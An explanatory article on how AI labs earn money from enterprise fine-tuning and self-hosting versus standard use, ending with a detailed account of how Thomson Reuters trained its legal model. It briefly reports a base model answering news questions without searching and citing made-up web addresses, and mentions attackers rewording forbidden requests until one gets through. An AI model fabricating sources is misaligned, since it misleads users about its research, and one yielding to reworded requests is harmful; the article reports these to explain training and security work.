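# Fine-tuning base models for enterprises as a business for AI labs, and how its revenue differs from consumer chatbot revenue

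## What does it mean for a company to fine-tune and host its own model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A company that fine-tunes a language model starts with one that somebody else built and trains it on examples of its own work, producing a version no other company has. Some companies also want to self-host that version, which means running it on hardware or in a cloud account that they control. A job-search site, a telephone company, hedge funds, legal software makers and a government agency have all fine-tuned or self-hosted models in recent years. Whether the lab that built the original model earns money from this work depends largely on who holds the model's weights.

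### From base model to chatbot

The weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. A fairly short program uses them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sellers charge for most use of these models by the token. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, is one of the few developers that publish the details of how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training for a version with 32 billion weights. Pretraining used about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining then concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and a last stage taught the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model in the strict sense. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with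 an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. The Olmo team trained the base on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. From the same base they made one model that reasons at length before it answers and another that replies directly. Training the base took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and post-training the reasoning model took about nine more. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run comes to $2.75 million, excluding salaries and abandoned ideas. Frontier labs, which train general models at or near the highest current capability and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend far more. Most of the computing for Olmo went into the base model, which a company can take ready-made,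 and this partly explains why companies fine-tune.

In commercial use, "base model" refers more loosely to any model that serves as the starting point for further training. OpenAI has used the term both ways. When it announced in 2023 that it would switch off its original "GPT-3 base models", it meant models without chat training. In *Deprecations*, its running list of withdrawals, OpenAI promises that a customer's fine-tuned model will keep working until it retires the "underlying base model", which can be a model such as GPT-4.1 nano that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

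A company that starts from a strict base model has to do the chat training itself. It may also have trouble finding such a model, since developers sometimes release only the chat-trained version. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that the Chinese company Alibaba has not released a base model for the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.

Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights, subject to a licence. The licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, permits modified versions. However, The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that firms that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2, stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and customers use the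 model over a network. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer offers the service, and they cannot download the fine-tuned weights.

### Four ways to fit a model to a company

Prompting is the lightest way to adapt a model. The company includes its instructions, and perhaps a few worked examples, in the text it sends to the model with each request. The model's weights don't change. A handful of examples is enough, but the prompt can only hold so many, and the company pays for the same instruction tokens with every request.

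Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. In the usual arrangement, described in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), the company first splits its manuals, reports or case files into chunks. A separate model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. The user's question is converted the same way, and the nearest chunks are added to the prompt. Newer systems let the chatbot run searches and database queries itself. Retrieval requires documents but no labelled examples, and a company can correct an outdated answer by replacing a file. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for enterprises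 whose questions concern documents the vendor never trained on. It identifies the search step as the weak point, because the model will faithfully quote the wrong passage if the search returns one.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the company supplies example inputs paired with the outputs it wants. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reported benefits from under 100 examples, with steady gains each time the number doubled. One early customer, the tax-software firm Keeper Tax, added about 500 examples a week and saw accuracy rise from 85% to 93%. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a newer form, the company supplies tasks and a way to grade the model's attempts, and doesn't need to write example answers. Many projects reduce the cost with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

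Fine-tuning most dependably changes a model's behaviour. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it gave as examples a consistent output format, a brand's tone of voice, and habits such as always replying in German. Prompts no longer need to include instructions the model has learned in training, and early testers shortened theirs by up to 90%. It is harder to establish whether fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs also teaches a model new facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that a higher score afterwards may reflect only practice with the expected form of answer.

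Continued pre-training is the heaviest of the four and is meant to add knowledge. The company trains the model on large amounts of text from its own field, using the same method that made the base model, next-token prediction over unlabelled text. HTX, a Singapore government agency, did this with the French lab Mistral. Their *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes training a Mistral base model on a further trillion tokens weighted towards Singapore and south-east Asia, with essential sources such as Singapore's legislation repeated up to four times. They mixed in some of the original training data because a model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills. Since they had started from a strict base, they then had to do all of the post-training. HTX wanted the knowledge in the weights so that the model could work without searching the web in an air-gapped setting,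 one cut off from outside networks.

Few companies own text on that scale, but smaller projects count too. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tried prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning before it asked OpenAI for a custom model. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that this model added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material, a hundredth of the Singapore figure. The project looks much closer to continued pre-training than to building a model "from scratch", as OpenAI describes such work, because the steps listed for Harvey begin at midtraining. Companies can also combine these methods, since a fine-tuned model can still take instructions and retrieved documents, and most serious deployments probably use several at once.

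### Where the model runs

A company can customise a model without hosting it, and vice versa, though people often speak of "having our own model" as if the two were one decision. Mistral and the data-platform company Cloudera, for instance, announced them separately in their partnership. One service lets businesses run Mistral's models in a private or public cloud, on their own premises or air-gapped, and the other trains custom models on a business's proprietary data.

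The three main places to run a model are the lab's own service, the customer's private area within a public cloud, and the customer's own machines. Each can host a standard or customised model.

| Where the model runs | Standard model | Customised model |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's service | Harvey's product, in the years when it ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The job site Indeed's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo |
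| The customer's area of a public cloud | An off-the-shelf Mistral model on Cloudera's platform in the cloud | A Mistral model trained on the customer's data, on the same platform |
| The customer's own machines | An off-the-shelf Mistral model on company premises | Phoenix-VL, built for secure government sites in Singapore |

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into one row of the table. OpenAI's documentation, which includes its *Changelog*, now lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as routes to its models, so a business can use a closed model through its existing cloud supplier. That may satisfy its security department, but it is not self-hosting in the full sense, because the business never holds the weights. With Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, the customer controls its data and the training code, while the provider runs the chips and stores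 the customised model, according to *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

### Three kinds of revenue

Consumer revenue is money from individuals' chatbot subscriptions and from advertising shown to them. A student's monthly payment to OpenAI for ChatGPT is one example.

Standard enterprise revenue comes from businesses that use the same model as everyone else and pay per token or per seat (one employee's access). Harvey was this kind of customer for years and, according to The Next Web, paid a rival for every model call it made on a client's behalf.

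Customisation revenue is money from training, licensing, hosting or supporting a model adapted for one customer. For example, Mistral's Forge is a service for building models on a company's private data. According to VentureBeat, it earns money from licence fees, data pipelines and AI scientists who work inside the customer's organisation.

AI labs can bill for customised models much as they do for standard ones, by the token. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.008 per thousand tokens to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, so three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. Output from the tuned model cost $0.016 per thousand tokens, so a customer would spend as much on its first 150,000 tokens of output as it had on training. On small jobs, training brought in very little and the income came from use.

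A company's spending on customisation does not always become revenue for a lab. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, released a model called Thomson in August 2026, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues put the total cost of development at about $40 million, covering staff, computing, subject experts and outside vendors. No frontier lab sold Thomson Reuters the underlying model. Conversely, a lab may sell almost entirely to businesses and earn almost nothing from customisation, if those businesses all use the standard model.

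### How commercial fine-tuning began

Fine-tuning is older than the chatbot business. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, many language models "had to be fine-tuned before they were useful at all", the OpenAI engineer Rachel Lim told EnterpriseAI (2021). GPT-3 could do a fair range of tasks from a prompt alone, which made it possible to sell one model to everybody and made fine-tuning optional. OpenAI began offering fine-tuning in December 2021, when it let developers tune GPT-3 with a single command.

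The better-known launch came in August 2023, when OpenAI introduced self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that a tuned version could match or beat GPT-4, its best model at the time, on certain narrow tasks. It said that by the following April, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. One of them, the job site Indeed, used a tuned model to explain job recommendations. It shortened its prompts by 80% and went from sending under one million messages a month to roughly 20 million.

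OpenAI had also announced a programme in November 2023 for customers who wanted its researchers to do the work with them, and in April 2024 it expanded this into two offers. Under assisted fine-tuning, OpenAI's staff helped with data, testing and methods that the self-serve product lacked. SK Telecom, a South Korean operator with over 30 million subscribers, spent several weeks with them tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. The second offer, a fully custom-trained model, was for organisations with millions of examples or billions of tokens. OpenAI's main example was Harvey, whose model gave answers that lawyers preferred to GPT-4's 97% of the time. OpenAI chose and reported these successes itself, but they give a fair idea of what customers were paying for. It predicted then that "the vast majority of organizations" would come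 to have customised models. In May 2026, it began to wind down the self-serve platform.

Open-weight models made it possible for companies to fine-tune without a frontier lab, since anyone could download the weights. New training methods also reduced the hardware needed. QLoRA, a 2023 refinement of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form, made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single chip, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. An industry then formed to support this work. Tinker opened in October 2025 with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and added more than 20 over the next year. By July 2026, Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* counted more than 25 start-ups working on reinforcement fine-tuning alone.

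In 2026 Harvey released Tenet, a legal model it trained with the infrastructure company Fireworks, using LoRA on about 150 Nvidia chips over two months. This time Harvey started from Moonshot's Kimi K3, although OpenAI is one of its investors. Harvey still uses other companies' models, and its software sends each task to whichever model suits it, including Tenet. Thomson Reuters (2026) likewise uses its Thomson model where that model has the clearest advantage and other leading models elsewhere.

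## Why do some companies want a model trained on their own data and run in their own environment?

Companies give six main reasons for wanting their own model: the need for knowledge missing from public data, cost, speed, confidentiality, protection against a supplier's decisions, and fear that the supplier will become a competitor. Only the first is a direct reason to fine-tune. The two concerns about suppliers are reasons to hold a model's weights, whether or not the company trains them further. A contract with the lab or a cheaper standard model often resolves concerns about cost, speed and confidentiality. This helps explain why many companies have expressed interest in their own model but few have put one into production.

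### Knowledge, cost and speed

Morgan Stanley has decades of in-house software, some of it in old languages such as Cobol. The bank fine-tuned a tool, DevGen.AI, on this code to turn old programs into plain English specifications, which developers use to write new programs. The bank estimates that the tool reviewed more than 9 million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours, or about 19 hours per developer (PYMNTS, *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It*, 2026). Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, went further and trained a forecasting model from scratch on its operational data. According to Gradient Flow, the model worked better when Datadog left out all public datasets.

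Retrieval is usually enough when an employee could answer the question by finding the right document. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the model lacks a skill, such as reading a bank's old code or weighing insurance risks the way one insurer's underwriters do. Travelers, an American insurer, has announced a model for underwriting analysis and research. A company can use a fine-tuned model without running it itself. Indeed's tuned model, for example, ran on OpenAI's service.

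Cost has become more pressing as companies move from chatbots to agents, which work through many steps on their own. Ivan Lee, the founder of Datasaur, told The Enterprise AI Show that an agent's task can use 3 million tokens, compared with 2,000 for a chatbot question. He said AT&T, for example, now runs a growing share of its AI work on its own infrastructure. Datasaur sells private AI systems, so Lee stands to benefit from this trend. Fine-tuning can save money by making a small model good enough for a narrow job. Self-hosting saves money only if the company has enough steady work to keep its chips busy.

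The simplest way for a company to save money is to switch to a cheaper standard model, which doesn't require training a model on its own data or running one in its own environment. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026) cites spending data from 70,000 companies, collected by the payments firm Ramp. More than two months after its release, Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, accounted for only about 11% of what these companies spent on Anthropic's tools. The cheaper Opus 5 overtook it within about a month of launch.

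A smaller model also responds sooner wherever it runs, because most of the wait for a long answer is the time the model takes to generate it. Gradient Flow describes a specialised classifier, small enough to run on a device, that matched a model roughly ten times its size. Hosting the model nearby matters more where the connection is slow or unreliable, and the research firm Forrester suggests it for employees in the field and at remote sites.

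### Confidentiality

Training a model on private data does not keep the data private, and it can create a new leak because the model may repeat passages from its training data to any employee who uses it. A retrieval system can check whether that employee has permission to see a file before retrieving it.

Most companies want the lab not to train models on their data, keep it or let outsiders see it, and they can get much of this by contract. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Labs also offer some business customers zero data retention, which means the lab keeps no record of prompts and answers after processing them. A private area in a public cloud gives the customer more control over access and encryption. With these protections, a bank or law firm can use the same standard model as everyone else, and the lab earns standard enterprise revenue.

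But a lab can change such terms for its next model, as Anthropic did in 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model that it offered only to approved partners. The rule applied on every platform, including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses that had negotiated zero retention lost it for any traffic to these models and could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

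Anthropic's reason for retaining data was security. Some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version gets through. Anthropic said it would not train on the retained data and would log any human access to it. However, it could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

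Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Microsoft restricted employees' use of it, and CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* reports that the concern was customer data and confidential information passing through the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because they would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike its data-logging requirement and that this could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. That same month, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero retention for approved business customers and previewed a system for detecting misuse without its staff reading prompts.

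Fable's data-retention issues were serious enough that Anthropic discussed them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the discussion on page 49 and counts the issues among several likely reasons for a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion.

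It is hard to say how much the retention rules contributed to Fable's slow start. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that they had hampered adoption, but the analysts and investors Hammond spoke to mainly blamed the price. (Hammond's article attributes the rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic presents them as its own policy.) Customers who objected to the rules had easier options than building a model. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 5, kept their existing terms, and OpenAI was offering zero retention. Switching to either shifts standard enterprise revenue between models or labs without creating customisation revenue.

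Anthropic gave way within three months. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026) announced a system designed with more than 100 customers. The 30 days of data sit in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated software scans them for misuse. Customers can hold their own encryption keys and decide who reviews flagged activity. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," the security chief of Wells Fargo said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The system entered public beta in late November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). By default, Anthropic still keeps the data for at least 30 days for Fable 5.2, the current version. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*,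 eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time while they move to the new system.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between a lab that promises not to train on data and one that does not have the data. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never held their data. It is less clear whether a court could obtain logs that a customer stores for a lab's monitoring software. An organisation that can't let any outside software read its data has to host the model itself, as HTX does for its air-gapped sites in Singapore. But a standard open-weight model would meet that requirement just as well as a customised one.

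### Dependence on a supplier

A company that rents a model depends on its supplier, which may change the model, retire it or raise the price. Governments can also cut off access. Soon after Fable 5 launched in June, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw it on national security grounds, and customers did not get it back until 1 July. Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer-service AI company LevelAI, told CX Today that businesses should not depend on a public model provider for critical work because "this stuff can be cut off anytime".

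Holding the weights protects a company against most of this. An open-weight model on a company's own machines won't change unless the company changes it, though the company has to maintain it. Fine-tuning a closed model gives no such protection and makes the company more dependent on its supplier, because it can't take the tuned model elsewhere. OpenAI's customers had this problem when OpenAI began to wind down its self-serve platform. For many companies, it would be enough, and cheaper, to write software that can switch between suppliers. Forrester suggests considering a small self-hosted model as a backup when the main service fails.

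The fear that a supplier will become a competitor is harder to settle by contract. In a column for a Korean newspaper, *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* ("The AI market is splitting three ways"), the economist Christian Catalini (2026) compares AI labs with Amazon. In 2017 Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run their work for it on Amazon's cloud, because the spending strengthened its main rival in retail, though it had no complaint about the service. Catalini argues that AI labs now put their customers in a similar position as they move into finance, law, medicine and office work. Zero retention doesn't address this fear, because a lab that stores no customer data can still launch a rival product.

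A company with this motive can start by switching suppliers, renting an open-weight model from a cloud provider and paying the lab nothing. Catalini argues that if years of expert judgement go into tuning a model, the company will want to own the result and be able to move it. It then has a reason both to fine-tune a model and to control the weights.

Some companies in this position stay with their supplier. Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud while competing with Amazon's video service. Catalini's explanation is that Netflix competes with only one of Amazon's businesses, whereas Walmart competes with its core business. Harvey is in between, since it uses Tenet alongside other companies' models.

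Catalini expects most corporate AI budgets to end up in specialised systems that customers control. Even then, much of the money would go to computing, data systems, integration and security rather than model fees, so a lab might not receive most of this spending even if customisation became common.

### Legal reasons

Most privacy laws are less strict than companies suggest when they cite them, as they often do, as a reason to keep AI in-house. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, not trade secrets as such, and lets a company pass personal data to an outside processor under a suitable contract. It restricts transfers out of the European Economic Area but does not require a company to keep data on its own premises. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the GDPR's limits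 by writing that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data breached it. American health privacy law similarly lets a hospital use an outside provider that signs a special agreement, and Anthropic offers one.

Data-residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a country, are a stronger reason for local hosting. For example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies since 2018 to store their payment data only in India. A company under such a rule can use a closed model if the supplier runs the model and stores all the data in a local data centre. If no supplier does, an open-weight model on local machines may be the only practical choice.

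Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American providers to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. A European government agency that worries about this may prefer a European supplier or its own machines to an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. Banks in the EU have another reason to avoid being tied to one lab, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them since January 2025 to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. Neither law requires a company to fine-tune a model.

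Fine-tuning can bring legal duties. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. If the original model is not a systemic risk, the company's duties cover only the modification.

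Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing than this threshold. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens. Olmo 3 learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, so someone who continued to train the whole model would need some 1.8 trillion more to cross the threshold. Harvey's custom model from OpenAI used the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. HTX's project, with a trillion tokens, would come closer if it fell under EU law, but it would cross the threshold only if Mistral had trained the original model on fewer than about three trillion. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, can apply whether or not a company has changed the model.

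### How many companies do it

Surveys suggest that interest in open and customised models has far exceeded their use. In early 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 70 business leaders about their plans for generative AI, and 46% preferred or strongly preferred what the survey called "open-source" models, which are mostly open-weight. Some were aiming for an even split between open and closed models.

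Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 about what their companies were actually running. Only 9% of models in production were fine-tuned, while about half of deployments used retrieval. In mid-2025 it surveyed about 150 technical leaders and found that open-source models handled 13% of AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. In a survey of 495 decision-makers at the end of 2025, the share was 11%. These figures need some caution because Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which gains if customers believe that closed models are winning.

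The questions also measure different things, since the share of workloads can differ from the share of companies. A large company might tune one small model but send nearly all its work to a standard one. Companies that use an open-weight model also may not fine-tune it or host it themselves, because cloud providers rent out unmodified versions by the token.

Andreessen Horowitz returned to the subject in 2025 and reported that the 100 chief information officers it surveyed saw less need for fine-tuning as general models improved, because they could often get similar results by putting the relevant material in the prompt. The firm has invested in OpenAI but also in Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, which sell customisation, so it has a financial interest in both approaches.

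These surveys came before the open-weight models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, and the newer tools for training them, so use has probably grown since. After Thomson Reuters and Harvey released their models, Forrester wrote that the moment for fine-tuned models had "finally arrived". It still described their release across most enterprises as "a relative trickle", and expected companies with the largest and most distinctive datasets to benefit first.

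## How does a company turn a base model into its own?

To make its own version of a model, a company tests existing models on its own work, prepares data, trains the chosen model in several stages, checks the result and puts it into a product. Few companies need every stage. One that only wants to sort customer emails can stop after training on a few hundred example answers. Thomson Reuters went through nearly every stage to make its model, Thomson, and its engineers published details of each. Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million the company spent on the project over two years.

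### Choosing a starting model

Companies test candidate models on their own questions because public rankings poorly predict how well a model will do one company's work. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters chose Alibaba's Qwen this way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after testing several models on coding knowledge and on its own code.

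Size matters too, because the company pays to run the model for as long as it uses it. Thomson Reuters chose a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights, but only about 17 billion are active for each token, so it costs less to run than if all of them were. The team also made a small version of Thomson from a 35-billion-weight Qwen 3.6.

HTX in Singapore started from a strict base model, but Thomson Reuters chose models that had already been through chat training. Qwen could already reason and follow instructions, so Thomson Reuters had to avoid damaging those abilities.

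It also inherited Alibaba's choices about contested subjects, which matter to Thomson Reuters because it owns the Reuters news agency. Qwen scored 51.5% on the company's test of political neutrality. Before adding any legal knowledge, researchers from Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London made an intermediate model called Snowdon. They compared Qwen's internal activity on sensitive and neutral prompts, found the direction in which the two differed, and edited the weights to suppress it. They then trained the model on pairs of answers, favouring those that fitted a published set of principles. Snowdon scored 85.3% for neutrality, and Thomson eventually reached 97.3%.

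This step made the model less safe, though the team's first safety check barely showed it. On that check, Snowdon refused unsafe requests only 0.8 percentage points less often than Qwen. But Chen and colleagues also report a broader test of 11,167 cases, including attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen passed 94% of the cases and Snowdon 79%. Later training raised the pass rate to 90% in Thomson, still below Qwen's.

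### Preparing the data

A company with a large archive still has to find the useful parts, clean them and confirm that it has the right to train on them. Thomson Reuters has used less than a tenth of its content in continued pre-training so far, according to Kardos-Nyheim's *How we built Thomson* (2026). It used no customer data, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). When the team wanted examples of customers' tasks, its own experts recreated them.

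The team worked with DatologyAI, which specialises in training data, to cut more than 19 trillion tokens of public and private text to about 200 billion. They removed duplicates and badly formatted documents, and gave more weight to documents that resembled the work Thomson would do. They also removed text that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, since a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well on them.

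The final mixture had three roughly equal parts. The first was the company's own documents, such as court opinions, statutes, regulatory filings and news. The second was rewritten versions of those documents. For example, a language model turned a dense court opinion about prisoner transfers in Wisconsin into a short lesson with the legal questions, the analysis, and practice questions with answers. The third was general text, including web pages, mathematics and code, to preserve the model's other abilities.

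Rewriting difficult material makes it easier to learn from, but the model doing the rewriting can introduce errors, which the new model then learns. Chen and colleagues plan to work on this problem in their next round of data preparation.

### Adding knowledge without losing old skills

Continued pre-training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The amount each token adds to this average ranges from almost nothing, when the model confidently predicts the right token, to a lot, when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

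The team first ran short trials to set the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Training became unstable when the rate was too high and was too slow when it was too low. The full run for the large model then took about 12 days on 128 Nvidia B200 chips.

The main danger at this stage is forgetting. The same weights support many abilities, so changes that help a model with case law can make it worse at following instructions or writing code. The risk is greater for a model that has already had chat training, because continued pre-training trains it only to continue documents.

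The Thomson team found that mixing in general text helped but wasn't enough. They tried training more gently, with lower learning rates, shorter runs or LoRA. Each method reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less about law and tax. After the later stages of training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

A method called model merging worked better. The team trained the model hard on the new text and then averaged its weights with those it had before this stage:

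merged weights = (1 − m) × old weights + m × new weights

The number m sets how much of the new training the merged model keeps. The team tried four learning rates and four amounts of text, from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens, and merged the results in different proportions. The best models were trained heavily and then merged with a smaller share of the new weights, and they did better than the gently trained models on both specialist and general tests. Other companies should probably check this surprising result on their own models before relying on it.

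### LoRA

A company can carry out most of these training stages by changing all of a model's weights, as Thomson Reuters did, or by using LoRA. Language models store most of their weights in large tables of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. It then adds their product to the original:

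W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, so the two together, known as an adapter, have 131,072, or 0.8% as many as W.

Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so LoRA can still adjust every weight in W, but only in combinations of 16 patterns, a limit full fine-tuning doesn't have. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the original model.

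LoRA mainly saves memory, because training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it trains. The whole model still has to process every example, so LoRA cuts computation by only about a third. After training, the company can add BA to W permanently. It can also keep the adapter separate, which lets a provider serve many customers' adapters from one copy of the original model.

Early evidence suggested that LoRA, at the low ranks most people used, fell well short of full fine-tuning on new subjects but better preserved the model's performance on other tasks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared the two methods by training Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, on programming and mathematics, with about 100,000 questions and answers in some runs and up to about 20 billion tokens of raw text in others. It also found that full fine-tuning made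 changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allowed.

Thinking Machines Lab, which sells LoRA training through Tinker, was more positive in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). It found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples if the adapters covered all the model's layers and the learning rate was about ten times higher. In its reinforcement learning tests, even a rank of 1 was enough. The lab attributes this to how little information the adapter has to store, since each attempt at a task yields only a score. But LoRA fell behind when there was more to learn than the adapter could hold.

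The two studies are mostly compatible, since billions of tokens of raw text would exceed the capacity of a small adapter. The Thomson Reuters team's experience with continued pre-training fits this pattern too. However, LoRA does not prevent forgetting. Thomson Reuters used it in its early fine-tuning, and Lorica reports that the models got better at the intended tasks but worse at others. A low rank limits the variety of changes to the weights, but those changes can still be large. Harvey still used LoRA to train Tenet, so it remains a serious option for large projects.

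### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pre-training does, but usually scores only its predictions of the example answers. The model therefore learns to answer a contract question in the company's preferred way rather than write more contract questions. It will also copy any mistakes and inconsistencies in the examples.

Experts can disagree when they produce training examples. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts' scores for the same answers differed by nearly two points out of ten on average. A model trained on such judgements may learn a compromise that none of the experts would defend. Thomson Reuters had its experts practise on worked examples and tracked how often they agreed. When agreement fell, the team first checked the instructions for problems.

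The company also needed examples of commercial judgement. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, is important in most commercial contracts but rarely matters much in a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers who had recently left commercial practice helped teach the model such distinctions, which it was unlikely to learn from legal textbooks.

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause forgetting. Kardos-Nyheim cites research by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who found that a model's ability to follow instructions suffers most. This is serious for legal work, where an answer may have to follow a set format, apply to one jurisdiction and leave out certain topics. Thomson Reuters therefore skipped supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage. It put some question-and-answer material into continued pre-training and used other example answers in the preference training that followed.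 For a narrow task, where loss of general ability matters less, a separate supervised stage is still the simplest place to start.

### Learning from preferences

For preference training, Thomson Reuters used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Given two answers to the same question, DPO makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair, it reduces:

−log σ(β × [h(better) − h(worse)])

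Here h measures how much more likely an answer has become compared with a frozen copy of the model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference.

DPO measures only the gap between the two answers, so training can appear to succeed even when both become less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. The Thomson team added a term that directly rewards the model for producing the better answer. They also averaged h over the length of each answer so that long answers did not count for more.

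Lawyers chose between answers for some of the training data, but the team generated many pairs of better and worse answers automatically. A language model read a legal document and wrote a question that the document could answer. Several models then answered the question without seeing the document, and another model used the document as an answer key to pick the better and worse answers.

Other pairs corrected specific faults. In one test, Qwen answered about 80% of news questions without using the search tools it had been given. Its answers often looked well researched, but a typical one cited seven made-up web addresses. The team paired such answers with responses that began by searching.

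The company also had to decide how much of each kind of data to use, which Gradient Flow describes as "still closer to craft than process". The Thomson team used an automated search, with many trials on the small model and fewer on the large one. The best mixture for the small model did worse on the large model than a hand-picked mixture, so the team had to continue the search on the large one. This makes it risky for a company to choose its data mixture using a small model and then spend most of its budget on a large one.

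### Practising in a copy of the product

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Thomson Reuters used a method that compares each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

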